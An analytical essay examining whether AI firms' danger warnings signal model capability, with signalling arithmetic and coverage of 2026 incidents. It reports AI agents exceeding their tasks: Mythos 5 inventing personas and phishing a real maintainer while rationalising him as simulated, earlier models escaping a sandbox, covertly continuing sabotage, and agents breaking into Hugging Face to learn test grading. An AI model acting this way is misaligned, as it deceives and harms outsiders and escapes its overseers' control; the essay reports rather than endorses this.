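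A buyer could infer from the July test that Mythos 5 can write code, plan over many steps and keep going when a plan fails. The test reflects much less well on its reliability. Järviniemi and colleagues replayed the attack in a simulation, adding evidence to the model's notes that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the exercise. With 16 such additions, Mythos 5 continued the attack in every sample. With a further section telling it not to attack, it continued in three of 25. Yet when the researchers asked it directly, it often answered that the attack would harm a real person. A company that checks an AI agent by asking whether it understands the rules could therefore get excellent answers from an agent that breaks those rules halfway through a long job.

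### One incident, three descriptions

A journalist could accurately write that an AI invented several people and used them to pressure a programmer. It would be just as accurate to write that an AI went beyond its assignment and lied to a stranger, or that an AI solving a puzzle wrongly decided a real programmer was part of it and spent its time on an attack that failed.

Readers of the first sentence would probably think the model was remarkable and wouldn't think much about whether a customer could control it. The second makes the model sound clever but untrustworthy, as if it had understood the rules and decided to ignore them. The third makes it sound like faulty software, and nobody would accuse a company of advertising if it worded a warning that way.

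Press coverage of the July test leaned towards the first two. The Record reported that the agent had created fake personas, planted malicious code in a real project and sent phishing emails, "all without human instruction". This reads like a list of accomplishments and suggests that the model succeeded more than it did. Arghire (2026) chose a headline about disobedience, *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack*. By October there was evidence for that description, but in August AISI had said it could not be certain when the agent understood that its actions were real.

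The same choice arose over an earlier disclosure. Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances* links to its own article headlined "Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies: Real worry or marketing?" Hacking three companies sounds impressive enough to raise the question. But Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that these attacks, and a fourth that Anthropic found later, happened in tests built by an outside partner. Claude was told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the internet. "Company leaves test connected to the internet" would have been an equally fair headline, and it would not have raised the question of marketing.

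The word "rogue" makes it harder to tell dangers that imply capability from dangers that imply failure. Veiga (2026), in *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity*, explains that an AI agent "goes rogue" when it acts beyond the task people gave it. This covers both an elaborate deception and a program that deletes the wrong folder. Listeners who hear only that a model went rogue can't tell how much skill was involved, and may assume it took a lot.

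Anthropic's own phrase, "a severe form of dishonesty", belongs with the descriptions of disobedience. It is damaging to a company that sells software for unsupervised work, and harder to read as a disguised boast than a list of the model's exploits would be. But it still implies that the model can deceive people, which "malfunction" would not.

### Error, test design or skill

Some critics deny that such incidents are evidence of new capability. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, report that security practitioners mostly blamed the companies for neglecting basic precautions and saw no new milestone in hacking. In the most prominent case, hundreds of OpenAI agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face to find out how a test was grading them. Kapoor and Narayanan agree that these incidents are mainly examples of poor security, and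 describe the agents as "incompetent at hiding their traces". Ciaran Martin, the first head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* that people had lumped together incidents that had different causes but shared a lack of monitoring.

These critics are most persuasive about the tests in which Claude was told it was in a simulation. Attacking a target after being told it is imaginary is hardly disobedience, so the break-ins are weak evidence that the models are inclined to misbehave. They are still evidence that the models could get into real systems.

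AISI's test is harder to dismiss. The institute acknowledges that the test's design enabled the behaviour "to some degree". In some runs, a mistake in the prompt led Mythos 5 to believe that no permitted solution existed, and nobody had told it to leave outsiders alone. But the model acted the same way in other runs when it had the instructions it needed to solve the exercise properly.

Mythos 5 also made mistakes, such as often inferring from a file called CLAUDE.md that the maintainer was an AI agent, although human programmers who use AI assistants keep such files too. Järviniemi and colleagues identified 15 kinds of invalid argument in the models' answers, and every one favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which would have made the attack acceptable. Mythos 5 used these arguments more often than less capable Claude models, so lack of ability doesn't explain them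 well. The researchers think its reasoning was biased towards conclusions that would let it finish the task, but they say their evidence about the cause is indirect because they don't know how Anthropic trained the model.

The critics' objections apply mainly to propensity. A badly designed test can lead a model to try something it would not try elsewhere, but it can't give the model the ability to write malicious code or invent a plausible programmer. How much skill the model had is less clear, since an alert maintainer stopped the attack. AISI considered the margin narrow in several cases, because it depended on people being vigilant and no technical barrier would reliably have stopped a more capable agent.

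### The mountaineering guide

Anthropic has argued that a model can become more dangerous even as its behaviour improves. In April it described Mythos Preview as its best-aligned model so far, meaning the one that most reliably acted as intended, but also as the one that posed the greatest alignment-related risk. Verma and Tkeshelashvili (2026) quote Anthropic's analogy in *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*. An experienced mountaineering guide is more careful than a novice, but her clients may be in more danger than the novice's because they hire her for harder climbs and she can take them to more dangerous places.

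For example, suppose a novice leads 100 easy climbs, makes a serious mistake on 2% of them, and one mistake in 50 is fatal. The expected number of deaths is 100 × 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.04. An expert who leads 100 hard climbs makes a serious mistake on only 0.5% of them, but one mistake in five is fatal, so the expected number of deaths is 100 × 0.005 × 0.2 = 0.1. This is two and a half times the novice's number, even though the expert makes only a quarter as many mistakes.

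If this is what happened with Mythos Preview, the warning implies a good deal about its capability. Risk rose while misbehaviour fell, so the increase must have come from what the model could do and the work people would trust it with. A buyer with easy tasks might even find it safer than its predecessors, because it misbehaves less.

Verma and Tkeshelashvili think the guide analogy is faulty because a guide's clients can choose not to climb. They compare people who depend on AI to passengers on a plane with AI as its engine. This is a good objection to any suggestion that the people at risk have agreed to the risk, but it doesn't affect the arithmetic, which applies to planes as well as guides.

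A more serious problem for the analogy is that Mythos Preview may not have consistently been the more careful guide. Earlier internal versions had escaped from a restricted environment and publicised the exploit on public websites, and one had shut down more computing jobs than it was told to. Anthropic said that nearly all the severe incidents involved these earlier versions and that the final model was "greatly improved". But in an AISI test that gave models a record of sabotage already under way, Mythos Preview continued the sabotage at twice the rate of earlier models, mostly covertly. If misbehaviour increased along with ability in some situations, part of the added risk came from worse behaviour. The warning would then be weaker evidence of capability than the analogy implies, and would also suggest that the model is less reliable.

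### When a reassurance signals weakness

A reassurance about a model's risks can imply that the model is weak. Anthropic's August risk report argued that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low. Its first claim was that the models were unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", roughly the ability to do harm without anyone noticing.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities. They put less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Their review was fairly light, since they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto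 publication but made no redactions, and METR says the company's feedback did not change the review's conclusions.

Suppose every weak developer could truthfully say that its model is too limited to cause a catastrophe, and 60% of strong ones could. The statement would then have a likelihood ratio of 0.6, and would lower a 30% chance that the developer is strong to about 20%. A reassurance based on safeguards can instead suggest capability. When Anthropic released Fable 5 with filters that restricted its hacking skills, it implied that the model had such skills. A listener therefore needs to know why a developer thinks its model is safe.

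METR's reason is only slight evidence of weakness, because METR set such a high standard. The report focused on two models, including Mythos 5. Both a mediocre model and one of the best in the world can fall well short of what a catastrophe would require. The review is therefore good evidence that Anthropic's models had limits in July, but it does little to help a customer choose between Anthropic and a competitor.

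A low risk rating can also coexist with rapidly growing capability. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) examined the danger that AI could take over much of AI research. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought those models might plausibly have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. That second judgement is more informative than the low risk rating.

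A reassurance based on a model's weakness also goes out of date. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 20 November 2026) reported that public models were quickly getting better at skills relevant to AI research, and that these skills were becoming harder to measure. In October 2025, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* had examined Anthropic's argument that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low but not negligible. By August 2026, Anthropic had raised its misalignment risk rating from "very low" to "low". Either stronger models or that summer's incidents could explain the change, so even a higher rating is ambiguous evidence of capability.

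### Power that a customer can use

A buyer who correctly infers that a model is powerful still has to decide whether it would be useful to them. A software company could expect to benefit from the general coding ability behind Mythos Preview's hacking skill, but it is less clear that a hospital or an accountancy firm could.

Skill at hacking may be a poor guide to how well AI does other work. Kapoor and Narayanan argue that hacking has unusual properties that let AI agents do it on their own. They also admit that they had underplayed how uneven AI's abilities are, and so had underestimated how quickly it could improve at cybersecurity. Fast progress in one field may not carry over to others. Claude, for example, has given wrong answers about voting deadlines, even though its developer has an excellent hacking model.

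The product on sale may also differ from the model the warning describes. AISI said the models in its July test were not commercially available in the configurations it used. Ordinary customers get a version with the filters switched on, which is safer but lacks some of the reported capabilities.

CTech pointed out that technology companies are promoting autonomous agents like those in AISI's test as the next generation of business software. The persistence Mythos 5 showed in July is part of what they are selling. A business wants an agent that keeps working when its first approach fails, but it also needs the agent to stop before deceiving a supplier.

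Suppose a finished task is worth 100 to an accountancy firm, and an agent that oversteps its instructions costs it 400. A powerful agent that finishes 80% of its tasks and oversteps on 10% is worth 80 − 40 = 40 per task on average. A more modest agent that finishes 60% and oversteps on 1% is worth 60 − 4 = 56, so the firm should buy the modest one. A security team working on a sealed network might lose only 50 when an agent oversteps. For that team, the powerful agent is worth 80 − 5 = 75 and the modest one 60 − 0.5 = 59.5, so it should choose the powerful one. A warning that a model can break into computers helps both buyers estimate its power, but the accountancy firm also needs to know how often the model oversteps.

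## Audiences that discount alarm

When weak developers notice that warnings impress people, some will start issuing warnings too. In the opening example, 40% of the 300 strong developers and 10% of the 700 weak ones issue warnings, so a developer that warns has about a 63% chance of being strong. If 35% of the weak ones warn, 245 of them join the 120 strong ones, and the chance falls to about 33%, barely above the 30% a listener would have assumed without hearing a warning. If 40% of the weak ones warn, strong and weak developers are pooling, and a warning carries no information about which kind a developer is.

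How many weak developers imitate the warning depends on how much each loses by giving it. Suppose listeners estimate the chance that a developer is strong, and each percentage point of that estimate is worth 1 to the developer. Suppose also that listeners know how often each kind of developer warns, and that 40% of strong developers warn no matter how many weak ones do. A weak developer that warns gains the difference between listeners' estimates for developers that warn and for those that stay silent. More weak developers will start warning until that gain equals what they lose by doing so.

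| Cost of a warning to a weak developer | Weak developers that end up warning | Chance that a developer that warns is strong |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 30% |
| 10 | about 30% | about 37% |
| 20 | about 21% | about 45% |
| 30 | about 15% | about 53% |

Imitation destroys the signal completely only if developers lose nothing by issuing a false warning. If they lose even a little, warnings still carry some information, though much less than listeners would expect if they remember when few weak developers issued them.

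Critics of criti-hype can weaken the effect they describe if listeners widely believe them. Suppose they persuade everyone that 35% of weak developers issue warnings, when the true figure is still 10%. Listeners then think a developer that warns has a 33% chance of being strong, and a silent one a 28% chance. A developer now gains less than 5 by warning, so a weak developer that would have to give up 10 to do so stays silent.

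It also makes listeners' estimates too low, since a warning in this case should have raised them to at least 63%. Developers that keep warning a sceptical audience mostly have some other reason to, such as real worry or legal advice. That makes them more likely to be sincere, but a sincere developer can still have an ordinary model.

### Recognising a tactic

*The Persuasion Knowledge Model* (1994) explains how audiences become suspicious. Marian Friestad and Peter Wright argued that people respond to a sales message using what they know about the subject, the speaker and persuasion tactics. People learn about these tactics from experience, friends and commentary on advertising. An article about criti-hype therefore gives its readers a new way to interpret the next warning.

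Friestad and Wright called the result a "change of meaning". A customer may enjoy a shop assistant's compliment until she realises that he says the same to everyone who tries on a jacket. Similarly, someone alarmed when Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview might reinterpret the decision after hearing Altman call it fear-based marketing, even though he has learned nothing new about the model.

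People don't always consider a speaker's motive. In experiments published in 2000, Margaret Campbell and Amna Kirmani asked participants about a sales assistant who flattered a customer. The assistant seemed less sincere if he did it before the sale, when he had an obvious motive, but people whose minds were busy with something else were less likely to notice that motive. A frightened reader trying to work out whether AI will kill her may likewise give little thought to who benefits from the warning.

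Knowing about tactics can also mislead people who know little about the subject. On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic, and Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's Alignment Science team, publicly agreed with him and put the chance of human extinction within a decade at more than 10%. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), many people took Hubinger's post for either a disastrous gaffe or deliberate fear marketing, with Anthropic's stock market flotation only weeks away. People could therefore draw opposite conclusions about the company from the same sentence, since a gaffe would have been against its interest and marketing would have served it. But Axios pointed out that prominent researchers had been saying much the same for years. The timing looked more suspicious to people who didn't know that.

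### How a speaker earns and loses trust

Listeners can also judge a developer by whether its earlier statements were true. Joel Sobel's *A Theory of Credibility* (1985) considers an adviser who may be a friend or an enemy. A friend wants what the listener wants and tells the truth, but an enemy, who wants the opposite, often tells the truth too so that the listener will believe a later lie.

Suppose a listener thinks an adviser is equally likely to be a friend or an enemy, and expects an enemy to tell the truth half the time. The chance that the adviser is a friend rises to 67% after one accurate statement, 80% after two and 89% after three. A single false statement reduces it to zero, because a friend in this model never says anything false.

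An enemy does best to lie when the stakes are high, so a record of accuracy on small matters is limited protection against a lie about a large one. A developer that has reported its benchmark scores honestly for years might still exaggerate just before it sells shares to the public.

Real advisers also make honest mistakes. Roland Bénabou and Guy Laroque extended Sobel's model in 1992 to financial insiders and commentators whose information is imperfect. Listeners can't be sure whether a wrong forecast was a lie, so a dishonest forecaster can mislead them repeatedly without losing all credibility. If a friend in the example is wrong 10% of the time, the chance that the adviser is a friend rises to 85% after three accurate statements, then falls only to 54% after a false one.

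Anthropic's claims about software have a mixed record. Security firms confirmed that most of the flaws they reviewed were real, but maintainers thought many were less serious than Claude had rated them. People who therefore doubt Anthropic's severity ratings can still accept that its models find real flaws.

Nobody can build a record in the same way by predicting extinction, because no one would be left to credit a correct prediction. Survival would also be only weak evidence against the warning. Suppose a listener thinks it equally likely that the chance of extinction within a decade is 10%, the lower end of Hubinger's estimate, or zero. If ten years pass safely, the chance that the 10% figure was right falls only from 50% to about 47%, because survival was likely on either view.

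Jones instead judges the industry by a list of failed predictions, including Bill Gates's 2004 forecast that spam would disappear within two years and Elon Musk's promise of a man on Mars within ten. Both were boasts, and neither man runs Anthropic. In Sobel's model, trust in a speaker depends on that speaker's own record, so Gates's mistake about spam is no reason to doubt Hubinger. Jones also writes that fears about losing control of AI have not come true. When he published this in October 2026, AI agents had already broken into real companies' systems during tests, though nothing on the scale of the worst predictions had happened.

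### What false alarms do to later warnings

Tornado warnings have a much longer record. About three in four US warnings in the early 2000s were false alarms. In a 2009 study, Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter found that tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas where false alarms had been more common. An increase of one standard deviation in the false-alarm rate, a typical difference between areas, was associated with 12% to 29% more deaths.

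Other research found a weaker effect or none. Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter studied coastal residents in the Carolinas after two hurricanes in 1996 and concluded that earlier false alarms had little influence on whether people evacuated. Families also have to consider the strength of the storm and whether their house is likely to flood, and a needless trip inland is much less harmful than staying for a direct hit.

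Joseph Trainor and colleagues found in 2015 that people disagreed about what counts as a false alarm, and that their sense of how often false alarms happened did not match the local record. People were still less likely to take shelter in places where the actual false alarm rate was higher.

Including a probability in a warning can make people more likely to heed it. In an experiment published in 2015, Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn had participants use temperature forecasts to decide whether to salt roads. False alarms reduced trust in the advice, and making them slightly rarer did little good. When the advice included the probability of freezing, people followed it more often and made better decisions. Jones complains about the "round numbers" in extinction forecasts, but readers could at least tell from Hubinger's figure that he thought survival more likely than not. However, he couldn't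 base it on thousands of past cases, as a weather forecaster can.

Public reaction to AI warnings in 2026 suggests that people don't always stop listening when a warning is repeated. Coxon's post drew more than 110 million views. Fortune (2026) contrasts this with the smaller response when Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel-winning pioneer of AI, left Google in May 2023 to speak about the danger, and when two senior safety researchers left OpenAI a year later. It attributes the difference to a public backlash against AI, including opposition to data centres, that had barely existed before. Coxon pointed to the recent incidents in which AI agents escaped their test environments. People may have paid attention to a familiar warning because they had new reasons to think it might be true.

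Research on weather warnings is only a rough guide to how people treat AI companies. A weather service, unlike an AI company, doesn't sell the thing it warns about, so the public has little reason to suspect its motives. People also soon learn whether a storm arrived, whereas an AI company's false alarm could look like an error, a lie or a danger that hasn't materialised yet.

### GPT-2 and staged release

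People who accuse AI companies of crying wolf often start with GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI announced on 14 February 2019. OpenAI had trained its 1.5 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a model, to predict the next word in text from eight million web pages. GPT-2 could continue almost any opening in a plausible style. The announcement included a news story GPT-2 wrote about English-speaking unicorns in the Andes, which OpenAI said took ten tries.

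OpenAI chose not to release the full GPT-2 model, citing "concerns about malicious applications". It feared that people would use the model to write misleading news, impersonate others online, and mass-produce spam and abusive posts. It published a research paper and a version of the model about one twelfth the size.

OpenAI called the decision an experiment and said it was not sure the decision was right. It knew that other researchers could reproduce the model, but hoped a delay would give the field time to discuss what to publish. Many headlines left out this uncertainty and called the model too dangerous to release. Some researchers accused OpenAI of seeking publicity and of making its work harder to check. The computer scientist Zachary Lipton titled his response "OpenAI Trains Language Model, Mass Hysteria Ensues".

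OpenAI then released larger versions in May and August. Also in August, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two recent master's graduates of Brown University, released their own copy of the full-sized model, trained with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. OpenAI released its own full-sized model on 5 November. It reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far", but acknowledged that it could not know about every threat. Its partners had found that people considered the model's text fairly convincing, and that extremists could adapt the model to write propaganda.

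In the short version that sceptics usually tell, OpenAI called GPT-2 too dangerous to release, then released it, and nothing happened. OpenAI had warned about what people might do with convincing text, whereas Anthropic, when it warned about Mythos, could point to flaws that the model had already found. The two cases still invite comparison, partly because Dario Amodei and Jack Clark both worked on GPT-2 at OpenAI before they co-founded Anthropic.

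### Was GPT-2 a false alarm?

A precaution can be sensible and still turn out to have been unnecessary. Suppose releasing a model immediately has a 5% chance of causing harm worth 100, and a delay that would prevent the harm costs 2. The expected harm is 5, so the developer should wait. But in 19 cases out of 20, nothing would have gone wrong without the delay, and critics will be able to say it was unnecessary.

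Sometimes nothing goes wrong because people took precautions. Programmers spent years before 2000 repairing software that stored the year as two digits, and many people now remember the "millennium bug" as a panic over nothing. This explanation doesn't fit GPT-2 well. The copy by Gokaslan and Cohen was freely available for more than two months before OpenAI released its own model, so OpenAI's delay can't have prevented a wave of abuse in that period.

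OpenAI seems to have been right about the kind of harm but premature in warning about GPT-2. In May 2024 it reported disrupting five covert influence operations that used its much more capable later models, though it said the operations had not gained much of an audience. The warning would have been a false alarm if OpenAI had claimed that GPT-2 would soon do serious damage, but its claim was closer to saying that language models would become useful to propagandists and that developers needed to prepare.

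The case is also poor evidence that alarming announcements come from companies with weak models. GPT-2 achieved the best results then known on seven of eight standard language tests, without training specific to them. Someone who inferred from the alarm that OpenAI was a leading developer would have been right, even if they also worried too much about fake news. The published scores were better evidence of this than the warning was, and two graduates managed to copy the model, which suggests that OpenAI's lead was short. Still, people who cite GPT-2 as a reason to ignore later warnings tend to overlook that a warning can be wrong about danger but still correctly indicate capability.

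A developer can also abuse the defence that it was only being careful, because no single outcome can refute it. Stating probabilities in advance would help. If a company issued 20 warnings and gave each a 10% chance of coming true, listeners should expect about two to do so. If none did over many such sets of warnings, listeners could fairly conclude that the company was exaggerating.

### The dispute over motive in autumn 2026

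Coxon wrote in his resignation post that his warning was not a "marketing stunt". Fortune (2026) reported the denial alongside sceptics' view that companies talk about the threat to humanity to make their products seem all-powerful. The denial is weak evidence, because someone carrying out a marketing stunt would deny it too.

Coxon's finances are better evidence. Gizmodo's *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon’s Media Tour Has Begun* (2026) reports that he told Axios he had not been at Anthropic long enough for any of his shares to vest, so he would not profit if his statements raised the company's value. Gizmodo also noted that he had given The Wall Street Journal an exclusive beforehand and would now have more career choices than a week earlier. He may have wanted fame, but that would not give him a reason to advertise Anthropic. Hubinger still worked there, so he had more to gain from the company's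 success and more to lose by embarrassing it.

In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, Gary Marcus (2026), a prominent critic of the industry's claims, says he thinks the prediction of extinction by 2030 is absurd. But he credits Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic for about three years in total, with revealing what people there think. Coxon could be a good witness to his colleagues' sincerity even if his forecast is wrong. If he is right about them, the staff are not using the warnings as a deliberate trick, however the marketing department uses them.

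The technology critic Paris Marx made the opposite case a week after the resignation. *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World* (Marx, 2026) argues that stories about rogue agents and the end of civilisation generate press and impress investors, while the greater threat is the industry's damage to the environment. The full headline adds that the companies do this to fill their pockets, but press coverage and impressed investors are evidence only of the stories' effect, not of the companies' motive. Jacobin observes that the warnings have not hurt business, but the same could be true of many things a company does for reasons other than profit.

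Cal Newport had made a moral version of the charge in June, accusing AI companies of "doom trolling". His *Dear AI Companies* responded to *When AI builds itself*, an Anthropic report about AI that improves itself beyond human control. Newport imagines Ford publishing a glossy report about its fear that its pickup trucks might burst into flames, while saying it can do nothing as long as less cautious carmakers exist. He argues that if the companies believe their warnings, they should stop building the technology and try to stop everyone else, and that if they don't, they are frightening millions of people to enrich a few shareholders.

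Only the second possibility would make the warnings dishonest. A company that believed in the danger and carried on might deserve Newport's condemnation, but its warning would still convey what it believed. A third possibility is that a company believes in the danger but thinks, like Anthropic's Jared Kaplan, that holding back alone would not help if competitors continued. The AI researcher David Krueger described a similar view to Canadian members of parliament, saying in testimony published by openparliament.ca that the chief executives are scared of what they are about to build and want someone to defuse the race. This view may be self-deception, and it is certainly convenient for the companies, but someone who holds it is not lying, and his beliefs do not oblige him to stop alone.

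Newport's comparison with Ford also counts against the idea that warnings work as advertising, since nobody would think better of a truck because it caught fire. However, readers may see an AI's ability to improve itself as a sign of power.

Serazio's research on advertising raises another problem for the view that companies use fear to sell AI. He studied more than 70 television commercials for AI products and found themes such as efficiency and empowerment for entrepreneurs. Companies told viewers that AI could organise a book club or help a child write a fan letter. If executives thought fear sold best, their advertisements would probably use more of it. But they may use commercials to reach the public and warnings to reach investors. Serazio points out that hundreds of billions of dollars of investment followed the open letter of March 2023 that called for a pause. The letter evidently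 didn't scare investors off, but ChatGPT's success is a simpler explanation for their enthusiasm than the letter is.

Specialists outside AI companies also disagreed. At a briefing reported in SMC Spain's *Artificial intelligence, its ‘superpowers’ and the doomsday narrative* (2026), Ramón López de Mántaras, an emeritus professor of AI, saw the warnings as marketing, a distraction and an attempt to avoid responsibility. He particularly objected to describing models as if they were people, which makes them seem more autonomous and powerful to investors and customers. Senén Barro, who directs an AI research centre in Santiago de Compostela, saw no basis for claiming that an existential risk was imminent, but thought the cybersecurity risks were serious. Nuria Oliver, who directs the research institute ELLIS Alicante, said the tools were already dangerous because they could behave in ways nobody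 had predicted.

Krueger called the theory that extinction warnings are a corporate stunt "demonstrably false", because the concerns are decades older than OpenAI and Anthropic, though he allowed that chief executives may sometimes exaggerate to promote a product. *Isn’t this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders to increase status*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, also rejects the theory. Yudkowsky and Soares say they warned Altman and Musk against founding OpenAI and advised Amodei against making models ever larger. The supplement also cites concern from academics, members of Congress and the late Pope, none of whom had an AI product to sell.

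These people's warnings show that the fear was not invented to promote a product. They can't show why a particular company repeats it, because a marketing department can use a sincere idea. They also can't show customers which developer is strong, because Hinton and the late Pope had not tested Mythos Preview and would have had the same reasons to worry whichever company was ahead.

The authors' main reply is that AI is equally dangerous whether or not talking about the danger is profitable, so they ask readers to study how such systems would behave. This is good advice for readers who can assess the arguments directly. But someone who relies on a company's word about its unreleased model has no arguments to assess, and needs to know whether the company would have said the same about a weaker model. Evidence of a selfish motive is relevant to that question, but it can't show that the model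 is weak or that the danger is unreal.

### Who disbelieves, who is impressed and who stays away

A listener may doubt a danger warning, believe it and be impressed, or believe it and decide to stay away. Suppose 100 potential customers hear one. Twenty think the danger is invented and carry on as before, 50 believe the warning and sign up because they want something that powerful, and 30 believe it and go elsewhere. If each sign-up counts as 1 and each departure as −1, the developer's net gain is 20. The table shows what might happen when a critic tells these customers that the warning is marketing.

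| Situation | Disbelieve | Impressed | Stay away | Developer's net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the criticism | 20 | 50 | 30 | 20 |
| Criticism persuades 30 of the impressed | 50 | 20 | 30 | −10 |
| Criticism persuades 60% of the impressed and 60% of those staying away | 68 | 20 | 12 | 8 |

Criticism makes the warning unprofitable if it mainly reaches people the warning would have impressed. If the criticism reassures frightened customers just as effectively, the developer still gains, because it keeps some customers the warning would have driven away.

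People who disbelieve the danger make a warning matter less to the developer, whether it would have helped or hurt. A senior Pentagon official was one of them, dismissing Coxon's claim as a "doom loop", according to The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it*. People who are impressed by a warning give weak developers a reason to imitate strong ones. People who stay away because of a warning make it more damaging to issue one, which may discourage imitation if weak developers are hurt more.

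Most Americans don't regard the warnings as marketing. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports a Politico poll of 2,064 adults, which Public First conducted on 13–15 September, just after Coxon resigned. About half thought AI leaders who warned that the technology could kill humanity genuinely believed it, while a large minority, 26%, thought they were trying to make their products seem more powerful or important. But Public First asked about warnings of extinction in general, and did not ask whether they made people think more highly of any company's model.

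People can also believe a speaker is sincere without trusting him. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published in late September, 74% of adults had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. If both polls are roughly right, at least a quarter of Americans distrust these leaders but think their warnings are sincere. Readers reacted similarly to Walster's criminal, believing him when he argued for stricter courts.

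Many people who believe in the danger don't act on it. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports a survey of 3,008 registered voters from late May and early June in which 27% thought AI was likely to drive humanity extinct, but nearly all of that group left AI off their list of the two most important issues. People also use AI despite a low opinion of it. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) found in February that about half of adults used chatbots, including roughly one in four who used them daily, although more people expected AI to affect them badly than well. The group of ordinary customers who stay away may be small, but these surveys don't cover the businesses that buy most of the expensive models.

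Alarmed people may keep using AI while opposing it as voters. In the Politico poll, 48% agreed that AI was good enough and that development should pause, while 31% wanted it to continue. In Quinnipiac's poll, 30% wanted to stop work on powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and another 47% wanted to slow it down. Any resulting rules would apply to every developer, including those that never issued a warning. A company that frightens the public therefore shares the political backlash with its competitors but keeps any admiration its warning earns.
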